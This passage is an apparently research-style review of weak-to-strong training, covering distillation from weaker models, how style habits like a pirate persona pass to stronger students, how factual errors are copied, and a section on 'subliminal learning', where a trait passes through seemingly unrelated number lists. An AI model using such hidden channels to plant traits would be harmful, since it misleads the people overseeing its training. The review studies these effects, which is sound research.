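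The gap of more than 11 points between Direct-OPD and W2S-OPD is harder to explain, because the two methods have the same ideal target when they apply the shift with equal strength. Park and colleagues used the settings from the original papers, which may have favoured W2S-OPD. Yu and colleagues chose their settings for Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the sizes used in the new mathematics test. Feng and colleagues chose theirs for other pairs of models and warn that the best settings differ from pair to pair. Direct-OPD may also have had less time to learn, since scores were averaged over 150 updates instead of measured after 300. But the original Qwen3-1.7B student made most of its gain in the first 40 steps, so slow learning seems a less likely cause.

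All three papers report that their method did best in their own comparisons. A fairer test would tune each method separately for the same pair of models, and would include some students that perform better than their weak model before training and some that perform worse.

### Strength, answer length and the choice of checkpoints

The strength *k* matters because the size of the original reward can't be determined from the two versions of the weak model. If *k* is too small, the student barely changes. In the three-token example, a strength of 0.4 raises the second token's probability only from 24% to 33%, compared with 47% at full strength. If *k* is too large, the shift overrides what the strong model has learned. Yu and colleagues found that the student did worse than with plain distillation when *k* was low, and that scores fell on most tests when it was too high. They settled on 1 for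 mathematics and 0.75 for code.

Feng and colleagues adjust the strength automatically. They raise the weight of the KL penalty by 1% whenever the student's average score in a batch is positive and lower it by 1% when the score is negative, keeping it between 0.5 and 2.5, which correspond to strengths of 2 and 0.4. They found no simple rule for choosing a fixed value, because a higher average score went with better test results for some pairs of models and worse results for others. A very high score can mean that the student has started producing text to which both versions of the weak model assign low probability, where the ratio of their probabilities is large but unreliable.

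The same problem limits how long the training answers can be. After 40 steps, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 48.8 on the two AIME tests with a limit of 2,048 tokens, and 45.6 with a limit of about 6,000. The longer limit moved the student further in the direction of the shift, but its answers were worse. Feng and colleagues suggest that the weak model's probabilities become less reliable late in a long answer that it wouldn't have written. Training on short answers was enough to change the student's behaviour over about 16,000 tokens.

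The shift can also include a change in answer length. On Color Cube, a puzzle about rotating a coloured cube, Park and colleagues' weak model wrote much shorter answers after training, so the shift included a strong preference for brevity. With OPRD, the student quickly shortened its answers and improved at first, but its score levelled off at 52.5%, below that of reinforcement learning alone.

Replacing the earlier checkpoint, which had been the untrained weak model, with a copy saved after 30 updates solved this. The copy's answers had already become shorter, so most of the preference for brevity cancelled out, and the student reached 89.5%. The choice of the earlier checkpoint thus determines which effects of training the student receives, but someone has to notice an unwanted effect before it can be removed this way.

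OPRD can also make answers too long or too short if it enlarges only some updates. When it enlarged only the updates that agreed with the shift, answers grew towards the length limit and scores eventually fell. Enlarging only those that opposed the shift made answers short, and scores fell almost to zero. Park and colleagues therefore start by enlarging the first kind and phase in the second over 30 to 75 updates.

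All three methods need token probabilities from two versions of the weak model, or from two comparable models, on text that the student has just written. A developer with only the final weak model can't calculate a shift. The extra computation is modest because the weak models don't generate any text. W2S-OPD took 20% longer per step than plain distillation, and OPRD took 12% longer than reinforcement learning alone.

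### Sending the shift as text

A weak model can also pass on its shift as text, which the student can learn from without access to anyone's probabilities. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) does this with contrastive decoding, a way of writing text that favours tokens more probable under one model than under another. At each step, the weak model samples its next token from logits equal to:

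```
log w₁(v|s) − c · log w₀(v|s),   with c between 0 and 1
```

Setting *c* to 0 gives the trained weak model's ordinary text, and setting it to 1 gives text based only on the shift. In the three-token example, the probabilities are:

| Value of *c* | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| 1 | 21% | 58% | 21% |

A filter removes tokens that are much less likely than the trained weak model's first choice. Without it, a token whose probability rose in training from one in a million to one in ten thousand would have a shift of 4.6 and could easily dominate the others.

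The experiments covered general chat instead of mathematics. The weak models had 3 billion parameters and the strong ones 7 or 8 billion. The researchers first trained the weak models on pairs of answers, one better than the other, by direct preference optimisation, a method that rests on the same link between rewards and probabilities as the policy shift. They then fine-tuned the strong models on the contrastive text. When a separate reward model rated the weak models' text, values of *c* from 0.5 to 1 gave better answers than lower values. (The paper blames the drop on too much contrast, but in its own formula the lower values mean less.)

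In a second stage, the strong model learns to prefer the contrastive answer to one it wrote itself, on the grounds that the contrastive answer should have a higher implicit reward. But that reward comes from the weak model, so this stage could train a strong model to reject its own answer even when it is better than the contrastive one.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* reports an average gain of about 16.5% over the original models on two chat benchmarks. This suggests that a shift can be passed on through text, at least for chat. However, W2S-OPD has the advantage that its proxy teacher starts from the strong model's own logits, so the third token in the example keeps a probability of 47%. That token appears at most 21% of the time in the contrastive text, because the strong model had no part in writing the text.

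## Which habits of style reach the stronger model?

The stronger model most easily picks up habits that recur in almost every response, such as a persona, a typical sentence length or a preference for certain connecting words. In experiments, students trained on a weak model's text picked up its persona and also gave worse answers. In another experiment, a student trained on token probabilities became more like its teacher in style. None of these experiments compared text with token probabilities on the same habit.

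### Why style passes easily

Suppose that, of 1,000 answers from a weak model, 950 start with "Ahoy" and one names the wrong actor for a film. A student that trains on those answers gets 950 updates that make "Ahoy" a more likely opening and only one that favours the wrong actor. The student also doesn't need new knowledge to write like a pirate, because its pretraining data already included plenty of pirate talk and it only has to produce it more often.

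Text and token probabilities provide almost the same signal for a habit this consistent. It matters more which model writes the text and in which direction the KL runs. The table shows the gradient for "Ahoy" when the weak model uses it 95% of the time, treating all other openings as one alternative:

| How often the student already writes "Ahoy" | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.65 | −0.80 |
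| 0.1% | −0.95 | −0.01 |

On-policy distillation with reverse KL should therefore pass on habits the student already shows sometimes, such as heavy use of semicolons. It should pass on a persona very slowly if the student almost never adopts it. Fine-tuning on the weak model's text should pass on both.

Earlier work on weaker models imitating stronger ones also found that style passes more easily than ability. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined open models that imitated systems such as ChatGPT. Imitation improved the open models' style, persona and adherence to instructions, but fell short on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers had trouble telling the imitators from the originals, despite clear differences in ability.

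A strong student of a weak model already has the abilities that those imitators lacked, so copying only the style would be a good outcome. But the 2023 result doesn't imply that a strong student will copy only the style. The imitators may have failed to copy ability because they weren't capable enough, whereas a strong model can easily learn to answer as badly as a weak one.

### Sentence-level style under on-policy distillation

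Park and colleagues tracked the style of an 8-billion-parameter student during on-policy distillation. Its teacher had 4 billion parameters and, after reinforcement learning, scored higher than the untrained student. After 30, 60, 90, 120 and 150 updates, the student wrote 16 answers to each of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME. The researchers described each answer by 101 features:

| Category | Features | What they measure |
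|---|---|---|
| Connectives | 15 | Frequency of connecting words |
| Modality | 10 | Frequency of modal and negation words |
| Grammar | 64 | Frequency of grammatical words such as pronouns and articles |
| Punctuation | 8 | Punctuation marks per 1,000 words |
| Structure | 4 | Average and spread of words per sentence and sentences per paragraph |

They compared the student with its teacher and with another copy of the student after 150 updates of reinforcement learning alone. For each category, they averaged the features over all 480 answers and calculated:

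```
score = (distance to teacher − distance to RL-only copy)
        / (distance between teacher and RL-only copy)
```

A student scores −1 if its average style matches the teacher's and +1 if it matches the RL-only copy's. The student was closer to the RL-only copy in all five categories after 30 updates, but closer to the teacher in all five after 150. A second measure, which compares the full distribution of answers instead of their averages, fell from +0.135 to −0.190 over the same period.

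These scores show which model the student resembles more, but not how much it resembles either. If the two models are 1 unit apart and the student is 0.9 from the teacher and 1.0 from the other model, the student scores −0.1 despite being far from both.

The student had already caught up with its teacher on AIME after 30 updates, so stopping then might have kept most of the accuracy gain with less of the teacher's style. But part of that gain may have come from the reactivated reasoning mode.

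The student trained with OPRD stayed closer to the RL-only copy in every category at every checkpoint, and its value on the second measure rose from +0.316 to +0.447. But an answer check also sets the direction of OPRD's updates, so one would expect its student to resemble the RL-only copy, which weakens this result as evidence for a style-free policy shift.

Direct-OPD or W2S-OPD would test the shift better, because both train the student towards a target built from that shift. The style analysis includes neither method and no student trained on the teacher's text, so it can't show which format passes on more style.

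### A very small change in following instructions

Yu and colleagues found that on-policy distillation from a smaller teacher lowered their student's score on IFBench, the instruction-following test, from 26.3 to 25.9. The teacher scored 26.0, and they suggested that the student had absorbed the teacher's limitations.

A drop of 0.4 points is too small to support that explanation. With 1,000 independent answers, a score of 26% has a standard error of about 1.4 points, and reducing this to 0.4 points would take about 12,000 answers. Yu and colleagues report no margin of error. The student also ended slightly below its teacher, so imitation can't explain the whole drop. The same caution applies to the 0.7-point increase with W2S-OPD.

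### Learning a pirate persona from weak text

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, tested a case where the weak model has the desired style but gives poor answers. They told four weak models with 2 to 7 billion parameters to answer questions as pirates, and to stay in character even if they didn't know the answer. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, which the paper treats as larger and more capable, on those answers. These students received no instruction about pirates, so they could learn the persona only from the text.

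GPT-4o rated the students' answers to 100 questions each from TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval, scoring content and pirate style from 1 to 10. Students trained directly on the weak text learned the persona, but their content scores fell well below those of the untrained students, and fell further when the weak text was worse.

For example, when asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", the original GPT-3.5 Turbo listed "conduct", "construct" and "destruct". After training on text from Falcon-7B, one of the weak models, it greeted the user as a pirate and said it would be instructing them to find rhymes, but gave none.

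The content rating covers helpfulness, depth and detail as well as accuracy. A student that learned to give less detailed answers could therefore score lower, even if it could still answer correctly.

### Having the stronger model rewrite the text

The researchers kept most of the style and avoided most of the damage by having the strong model rewrite the training answers:

1. Put five questions with the weak model's pirate answers in the strong model's prompt.
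2. Add a new training question, and have the strong model answer it.
3. Fine-tune the strong model on its own new answers, without the examples in the prompt.

In one case, Falcon-7B's pirate-style answer wrongly named John Wayne as the actor who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. GPT-3.5 Turbo, given other pirate-style answers in its prompt, also answered in pirate style but correctly named Paul Newman.

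The method works because every example provides evidence of the same style, while the errors differ. Suppose the strong model starts with odds of 1 to 10,000 that a conversation calls for pirate talk, and each pirate answer is 20 times as likely in such a conversation as in any other. Five examples multiply the odds by 20⁵, or 3.2 million, raising them to 320 to 1. Somerstep and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the weight on all other styles shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, even if the weak answers contain errors. Their proof relies on what they admit is a strong assumption, that the strong model treats the examples as independent.

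They compared rewriting with two alternatives for GPT-4o mini. In the first, GPT-3.5 Turbo trained on the weak text and then wrote the text for GPT-4o mini. In the second, GPT-4o mini trained on two answers to each question, one from the weak model and one of its own. The scores below are averages over the four weak models:

| Training text | TruthfulQA content | TruthfulQA style | AlpacaEval content | AlpacaEval style |
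|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewritten by the strong model | 7.3 | 7.3 | 8.2 | 5.7 |
| Passed through GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.8 | 7.3 | 5.2 | 7.0 |
| Weak answers mixed with the student's own | 6.9 | 3.8 | 8.1 | 2.8 |

On TruthfulQA, the first two methods gave equally strong pirate style, but rewriting gave almost twice the content score. So pirate talk doesn't lower the content score by much, and the loss must come from something else in the weak text. Rewriting weakened the style somewhat on AlpacaEval. Mixing in the student's own ordinary answers weakened it far more, as one would expect if a habit passes easily because it appears in every answer.

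Some weak models passed on their style less well than others. With Falcon-7B's text passed through GPT-3.5 Turbo, the student scored 3.7 for style on AlpacaEval, compared with 7.3 to 8.7 for the other three, and its content score was also the lowest, at 3.2. Falcon may have written less consistently in the pirate style, but the paper doesn't report style scores for the weak models' own text.

Rewriting can also keep quirks that nobody asked for. Some weak answers included stage directions such as "adjusts eye patch", although the instructions only mentioned answering like a pirate. GPT-3.5 Turbo's corrected answer about Paul Newman ended with a wink, also written as a stage direction. To choose which habits to pass on, a developer could have the strong model first describe the style in one sentence and then answer with only that description in its prompt. Somerstep and colleagues report that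 this variant also improved the style scores.

### Habits that pass too completely or only in part

A habit that appears in every training text can become stronger than intended. In another experiment, Somerstep and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on short biographies of famous women in 52 male-dominated jobs, into which a GPT model had inserted factual errors. This text only imitates weak supervision, since no weak model wrote it. The share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's stories for these jobs that were about women rose from 71% before training to 100% afterwards. Its accuracy rating on biographies fell from 8.97 to 7.80 out of 10.

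When the strong model corrected the biographies before training, 96% of the stories were about women and the accuracy rating was 9.03. The researchers asked it only to improve each answer. When they had earlier asked it to infer the values behind the examples, the false accounts of women's achievements led it to pick up "toxic values".

A stronger model may also pick up only part of an unwanted habit. In *A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning*, Ye, Xiao and Hui (2025) trained small, old models from the GPT-1 and GPT-2 series to continue sentences without toxic language. The weak model's continuations had an average toxicity of 0.259. A stronger model trained on them scored 0.222, and one trained directly on non-toxic human text scored 0.200. Training on the weak model's text therefore closed 63% of the gap between the weak model and the model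 trained on human text. The paper reports the gap recovered as 0.373, but that is the share that remained. The paper also doesn't give the stronger model's toxicity before training, so the weak model's text could have made it either more or less toxic.

### Traits hidden in unrelated text

So far, a reader could have found the habit in the training text. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can also pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the experiment:

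1. Tell a model that it loves cats, and have it continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any output that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the copy to name its favourite animal.

The copy sometimes names cats more often than before. One proposed explanation is that some tokens are entangled inside a model, so making certain numbers more likely also makes "cat" more likely. Other researchers traced the effect to the digits where the teacher and student make different predictions. The effect disappeared when they left those digits out of the training loss.

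Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile in open models. They mostly used LoRA, a fine-tuning method that freezes the original weights and adds a small trainable correction to each weight matrix. The correction's rank limits how complex it can be. At rank 8, the correction to a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 66,000 trainable numbers, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

The table shows how often a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters mentioned wolves after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher. The rate before training was 8.9%. During training, every prompt began with Qwen's standard opening instruction, which gives the model's name and maker:

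| LoRA rank | Same opening in the test | No opening | ChatGPT's name and maker instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0% | 11.4% | 16.8% |
| 8 | 20.8% | 12.9% | 18.8% |
| 32 | 50.4% | 12.9% | 19.9% |
| 128 | 37.1% | 10.8% | 16.8% |
| 256 | 22.0% | 10.7% | 15.5% |

The trait appeared strongly only at middle LoRA ranks and only when the opening matched. In the other two columns, the rates barely changed with rank. Training all the weights instead of using LoRA removed the effect. For cats and eagles, switching off the LoRA correction at the word "Qwen" in the opening, and nowhere else, left very little of the effect.

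The evidence for the title's claim that the effect is an artefact of LoRA is strongest for these open models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, but they fine-tuned those through OpenAI's service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the service's training method.

### Why a shared starting model matters

A short calculation shows why a hidden trait can pass between copies of one model. Let δ be a small change to the model's parameters that gives the teacher its trait. Let *J* be the matrix that turns a small change in parameters into a change in logits on the training text, and *F* the matrix that turns a small change in logits into a change in probabilities. If the student starts from the same parameters as the teacher did, then to a close approximation:

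```
teacher's probabilities − student's = F J δ
student's first training step       = η · Jᵀ F J δ      (η = step size)
overlap of that step with δ         = η · (J δ)ᵀ F (J δ)  ≥ 0
```

The overlap can't be negative, because *F* is a covariance matrix. So learning to match the teacher on text about any subject never moves the student directly against the change that produced the trait, and usually moves it partly along that change. This doesn't guarantee a visible effect, as the result with full fine-tuning shows. The calculation fits the experiments only loosely, because the teacher's trait in the experiments came from an instruction, not from a change in its parameters.

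If the weak model is smaller than the student, the two have different sets of parameters, so no common δ exists and the calculation does not predict that the trait will pass. This applies even within one family, such as Qwen3's 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models. Entangled tokens would probably differ too, although models trained on similar text might share some. A hidden trait could pass more easily if the weak model is weak only because it has had less training. R1-Distill-1.5B, for example, is the starting point of the stronger JustRL-1.5B.

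A student model can pick up an obvious style from its teacher even if the two don't share a starting model. The pirate persona passed from Llama 2 and other open models to OpenAI's models because the style was visible in the training text.

Nief and colleagues trained their students only on sampled numbers. Matching token probabilities with forward KL should pass on a hidden trait at least as well, since it gives the same average training step as unfiltered samples, but with less noise. It could also pass on information that the filter would remove from samples. Even if a filter removes every answer that mentions cats, a full distribution still includes the teacher's probability for "cat" at every position in a list of numbers.

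How the teacher samples its text also affects how well the trait passes to the student. Always taking the most likely digit worked best for cats, while higher temperatures worked better for eagles. Nief and colleagues suggest that taking the most likely digit is enough when the teacher puts most of its probability on one digit at the positions that matter. When the teacher spreads its probability over several digits, the student's training text reflects that spread only if it is sampled at a higher temperature.

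## Which factual errors reach the stronger model?

The stronger model is most likely to learn the errors that the weak model makes consistently. Occasional slips largely average out during training. Whether the stronger model learns the weak model's wrong guesses depends on the format of the training data. Token probabilities and repeated samples can show that the weak model is unsure, but a single confident sentence can't. No format distinguishes a consistent false belief from a true one. Most of the direct evidence comes from classification experiments in 2023, and few of those tasks test factual knowledge.

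### Slips, guesses and false beliefs

The table shows three ways the weak model could come to answer "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra. "False belief" here means a wrong answer that the model gives nearly every time.

| Kind of error | Token probabilities | One sampled answer | Twenty sampled answers, typically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random slip | Canberra 95%, Sydney 5% | Usually Canberra | 19 Canberra, 1 Sydney |
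| Guess | Sydney 30%, Melbourne 25%, Canberra 25%, Perth 20% | Any of the four | 6 Sydney, 5 Melbourne, 5 Canberra, 4 Perth |
| Consistent false belief | Sydney 95%, Canberra 5% | Usually Sydney | 19 Sydney, 1 Canberra |

If the one sampled answer is "Sydney", the student trains on the same sentence in all three cases. Greedy decoding removes the slip, keeps the false belief and always answers "Sydney" in the case of the guess. Twenty samples or the full probabilities reveal the guess. But the slip and the false belief both put most of the probability on one city, so only someone who already knows the capital can tell them apart.

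Token probabilities can be harder to interpret than the table suggests. In a full sentence, uncertainty about the city appears only at the start of its name. Once the model has written "Mel", it gives "bourne" a probability close to 100%. Probability can also spread over different wordings of one answer, which doesn't reflect uncertainty about the fact.

A guess shows up in the weaker model's probabilities only if that model is less confident about facts it hasn't learned. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that overconfident wrong predictions appear as soon as a model starts to acquire knowledge. However, Burns and colleagues found that their weak models' confidence usually matched their accuracy fairly well, though those models had just trained on correct labels for the same task.

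### How many of the supervisor's errors students shared

Burns and colleagues measured copying by counting how often the student and its supervisor gave the same answer on test questions. With plain fine-tuning, this agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, which can happen only if the two share some errors. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, they give the same wrong answer on at least 10% of the questions, or at least a third of the supervisor's errors.

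Changes in accuracy during training are stronger evidence of copying than shared errors, which two models can make independently. On reward modelling, when the student was much stronger than its supervisor, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell well before it had seen every example once. The fall can't have come from memorising repeated examples, so the student was probably learning the supervisor's pattern of errors.

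Stopping training when the student did best against the correct answers raised the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. Stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels doesn't require the correct answers, but it recovered 10 points less on the language tasks.

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to tell harmless replies from harmful ones, using a smaller model's probabilities as labels. With more passes through the data, the larger models' accuracy fell towards that of the smaller model supervising them. The largest GPT-2 model eventually scored below its supervisor, the smallest GPT-2 model, which had an accuracy of 90.95%. If it had only copied its supervisor's answers, the two scores would have been equal,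 so it must also have made errors that its supervisor did not.

The students' confidence became better calibrated over the same period, because the small supervisors were better calibrated than the large models. A student that copies its supervisor also takes over how well the supervisor's confidence tracks its accuracy, for better or worse. Yao and colleagues prove a limit on how far the two models' calibration errors can differ, on a scale from 0 to 2:

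```
difference in calibration error ≤ 2 · √( 1 − exp(−KL) )
```

Even when the KL divergence between the models is only 0.01, the limit is 0.2, so it constrains the student only when the student is almost a copy of the weaker model.

Larger students agreed with their supervisor's errors less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting smaller models' errors when fine-tuning data is limited. But in a task with two possible answers, a student that agrees with a wrong answer is also wrong, and one would expect larger students to be wrong less often anyway.

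*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar et al., 2024) describes the disagreement between student and supervisor as erroneous knowledge that the student doesn't adopt. This is true only on balance and under the assumptions of the paper's proof for squared error. In a task with two possible answers, the student scores higher than the supervisor only if the supervisor is wrong in more than half of the cases where they disagree.

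In chess, where the supervisor supplied single moves, some students of very weak supervisors ended up worse than the same model without fine-tuning. Outside chess, all the students trained on probabilities, so the results show that students copy errors from probabilities, but not whether they would copy more or fewer from text.

### Supervisors with artificial errors

To find out which errors students copy, Burns and colleagues also built artificial supervisors by training linear classifiers on a GPT-4-family model's internal representation of science questions. Each supervisor could use only some of the features available to its student, so the student could reproduce everything the supervisor did. These students hardly improved on their supervisors.

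They then replaced the supervisor's errors with the same number of random ones, and the student became much more accurate than its labels. They also added random errors to the labels of a supervisor whose errors the student could imitate. The student averaged out the random errors but kept the systematic ones, so it was about as accurate as that supervisor was without the added errors.

The same thing happened in fine-tuning on language tasks, using labels that were wrong equally often but in different places. When the labels were wrong on the longest questions, students learned the pattern quickly. When the errors were random, students often kept improving throughout training. When the errors came from a real weak model, students often improved first and then started copying them.

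In the most extreme version, every question ended with a sentence giving the weak model's opinion, so the student could imitate the weak model just by reading that sentence. The fraction of the performance gap recovered fell from around 0.2 to 0.002.

A false belief about a single fact falls between these cases. The weak model may name Sydney as the capital of Australia with high confidence, but that error can't be predicted from its other answers. The student can therefore learn it only by memorising it, as it would a random error. A general habit, such as naming a country's largest city as its capital, is much easier to learn and would also affect the student's answers to questions that never appeared in training.

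### Training the student to trust its own answers

The confidence loss, which raised the gap recovered to nearly 80% on the language tasks, works by mixing the student's own answer into its target:

```
target = (1 − α) · weak model's probability
         +   α   · student's current answer, rounded to 0 or 1
```

For the largest students, α rose gradually to 0.75 over the first fifth of training. Suppose a statement is true, and the weak model gives it a probability of 30% while the student gives it 80%. The student's answer rounds to 1, so the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 = 82.5%, and the student keeps its answer. If the student had started at 40%, its answer would round to 0 and the target would be 7.5%, lower than either model's estimate. The loss therefore reinforces the student's existing answer whether it is right or wrong.

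The method reduced the student's agreement with its supervisor mainly on questions the supervisor had got wrong. It helped little, or did harm, when the two models were close in size. Even with the largest differences in size, it recovered only 0.046 of the performance gap when the question included the weak model's opinion.

This version is also hard to apply to written text. It sets the rounding threshold so that half the answers in each batch become 1, which makes sense only for a task with a few, evenly balanced answers. Burns and colleagues tried an alternative that might suit text, in which the target is the product of the two models' probabilities, rescaled to sum to 1. In the earlier three-token example, the right token would get 62%. This alternative helped in early tests on two tasks, but less than the main version.

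EleutherAI tested the confidence loss and several other remedies with its half-billion-parameter supervisor and 8-billion-parameter student. The confidence loss beat plain training on 16 of 21 datasets, but tests on the size of the differences gave weak evidence of a typical benefit (*p* = 0.135 and 0.079). On the few datasets where it did worse, the drops must have been large compared with most of the gains. EleutherAI notes that the original results also show little effect at roughly these model sizes.

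None of the other remedies helped consistently:

- training only on examples where the student was unsure
- dropping the 10% of labels that conflicted most with a simple classifier built on the student's internal activations
- replacing the weak labels with that classifier's predictions
- having the trained student relabel the data for a fresh copy of itself

### Discounting answers that change

If the weak model supplies only text, asking it the same question several times can recover some of the missing information about its confidence. In *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment*, Guo and Yang (2024) did this by varying the question. They reordered the options in multiple-choice questions and had GPT-4o reword grade-school mathematics problems.

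They then used the answers in one of two ways. Filtering keeps the half of the questions whose answers vary least, as measured by entropy. Reweighting keeps every question but gives more weight to common answers. If five versions of a question produce the answers 2%, 5%, 10%, 10% and 5%, each copy of "5%" or "10%" gets a weight of 0.42 and "2%" gets 0.16. If four of the five answers were the same, each of those four would get 0.95.

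The supervisors were Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, and the students had 7 to 13 billion parameters. "Weak" mostly means lower-scoring here, since one pair had the same nominal size and Mistral 7B outscored its student's ceiling on two tasks. The table gives average accuracy over the four pairs of models. Asking several versions of each question also produces more training data, so some rows limit the data to the original amount:

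| Model | HellaSwag | MMLU | ETHICS | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 82.4 | 44.8 | 81.6 | 7.3 |
| Student, plain weak text | 82.7 | 49.7 | 67.0 | 7.1 |
| Student, filtering, same amount of data | 84.1 | 50.5 | 81.6 | 7.7 |
| Student, filtering | 86.2 | 50.9 | 81.3 | 7.8 |
| Student, reweighting, same amount of data | 82.4 | 52.6 | 74.1 | 7.7 |
| Student, reweighting | 85.6 | 52.3 | 80.6 | 8.4 |
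| Student, correct answers | 88.5 | 58.0 | 86.8 | 11.3 |

The largest improvement was on ETHICS, a test of everyday moral judgement, where training on unfiltered weak text had made the students much worse than their supervisors. Filtering only brought them back to about the supervisors' level. MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, is the closest of the four to a test of factual knowledge. Gains there were one to three points, but for one pair filtering lowered the score from 50.9% to 45.8%. The GSM8K scores are very low because the prompt requires the answer before the explanation, and gains of about a point are hard to distinguish from noise.

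On all four datasets, the weak model's answers were less accurate the more they varied, so the method can find guesses, but it can't find consistent false beliefs. Suppose that, out of 100 answers, 60 are consistently right, 10 are consistently wrong and 30 are guesses, of which 20 are wrong. Dropping the guesses cuts the error rate from 30% to 14%, but the 10 false beliefs remain. Guo and Yang acknowledge that their method may work less well if the supervisor is consistently wrong.

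The format of the labels may explain why filtering helped here but not in EleutherAI's tests. When a student trains on probabilities, a label of 55% already affects it less than a label of 95%, whereas a student that trains on text gives a guess as much weight as a confident answer. Burns and colleagues, who also trained on probabilities, found that keeping only confident labels helped when about 60% of the labels were right and stopped helping at 70% to 80%. But the experiments also filtered in different ways, so the format is only a possible explanation.

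### Errors that both models already make

A student has little chance of correcting a false belief that it shares with its supervisor. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models' errors are beyond what their accuracy would produce by chance:

```
similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)
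```

Suppose two models each answer 60% of a set of four-option questions correctly. By chance, both would be right on 36% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on another 5.3%. If they actually choose the same option on 60% of the questions, their similarity is 0.32. The full measure uses the probabilities for every option. Unlike some earlier measures, it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

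Goel and colleagues then ran weak-to-strong training with 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets. Students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisor. This fits the idea that a weak model helps partly because it supplies knowledge the student lacks, but it doesn't show which of the supervisor's errors the students learned. They also found that more capable models make more similar errors. If that continues, comparing two models' answers will become a less effective way to catch factual errors.

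### False statements that conflict with what the student knows

A strong student often knows the right answer when its weak supervisor writes a wrong one. The closest well-studied case is fine-tuning on true facts that a model doesn't know. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked Google's PaLM 2-S each question many times, with different examples in the prompt. They classed a fact as unknown if the model never got it right and as highly known if its most likely answer was always right. They then fine-tuned the model on 6,142 questions and tested it on others:

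| Fine-tuning questions | All test questions, stopped early | All test questions, after 50 passes | Highly known facts, stopped early | Highly known facts, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known facts only | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |
| Unknown facts only | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |

When the training data mixed known and unknown facts, the model learned the unknown ones much more slowly. The unknown facts did little harm until the model had learned them, which is why stopping early worked. After full training on unknown facts alone, the model got almost half of the highly known test facts wrong, although none of them had appeared in training. The damage also spread to other kinds of questions. For example, learning where one place is could lead to errors about who founded another.

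Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" prevented the decline. A developer could make the same replacement wherever a weak model's answers to a question vary, but a stronger student may know many of the correct answers and would then learn to withhold them.

Gekhman and colleagues thought the model was learning to give answers that its knowledge doesn't support. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) concludes instead that the main cause is new facts interfering with stored facts about similar things. Kaplan and colleagues reproduced the effect in Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models, then taught a model invented facts about invented places. When the places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", the model began to make errors about real cities such as Milan. When the names were random codes, even a million new facts caused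 almost no such errors.

*How do language models learn facts?* reports that fine-tuning a model on new people quickly damages its stored facts about others, and that mixing old facts into the training data only partly helps. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes a study in which newly learned answers became more likely even in unrelated contexts.

Kaplan and colleagues greatly reduced the damage with token probabilities from the student itself. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, froze a copy, and continued training on known and unknown facts with an added penalty for moving away from the copy's probabilities. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the results were:

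| Training | New facts learned | Known facts not used in training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95% | 78% |
| Fine-tuning only the attention layers | 1% | 93% |
| Fine-tuning with the frozen copy | At least 93% | 91% |
| Known facts only | none | 96% |

The frozen copy gives less protection to a fact that the training text contradicts than to other facts. Suppose the copy gives "Canberra" a probability of 95% and "Sydney" 5%, but the training text says "Sydney". With the settings Kaplan and colleagues used, the combined loss is lowest when the student gives "Sydney" about 63%. Updating only the attention layers might block more false statements, since a model trained that way learned almost no new facts of any kind.

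These experiments suggest that a student would learn a weak model's isolated false statements slowly, and that learning them could damage related knowledge. They don't prove this, because the new facts were either true or about invented places. Gekhman and colleagues avoided false claims about real things. They argue that telling a model that Barack Obama was born in London changes a fact it may already know instead of adding one. A statement that conflicts with what the student already knows might be harder to learn, or it might cause more interference.

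None of the studies described here planted false facts in a weak model and compared how many a stronger model learned from its text with how many it learned from its token probabilities. Somerstep and colleagues came closest by training a student on biographies with planted errors, but no weak model wrote the biographies, and the student trained only on text.
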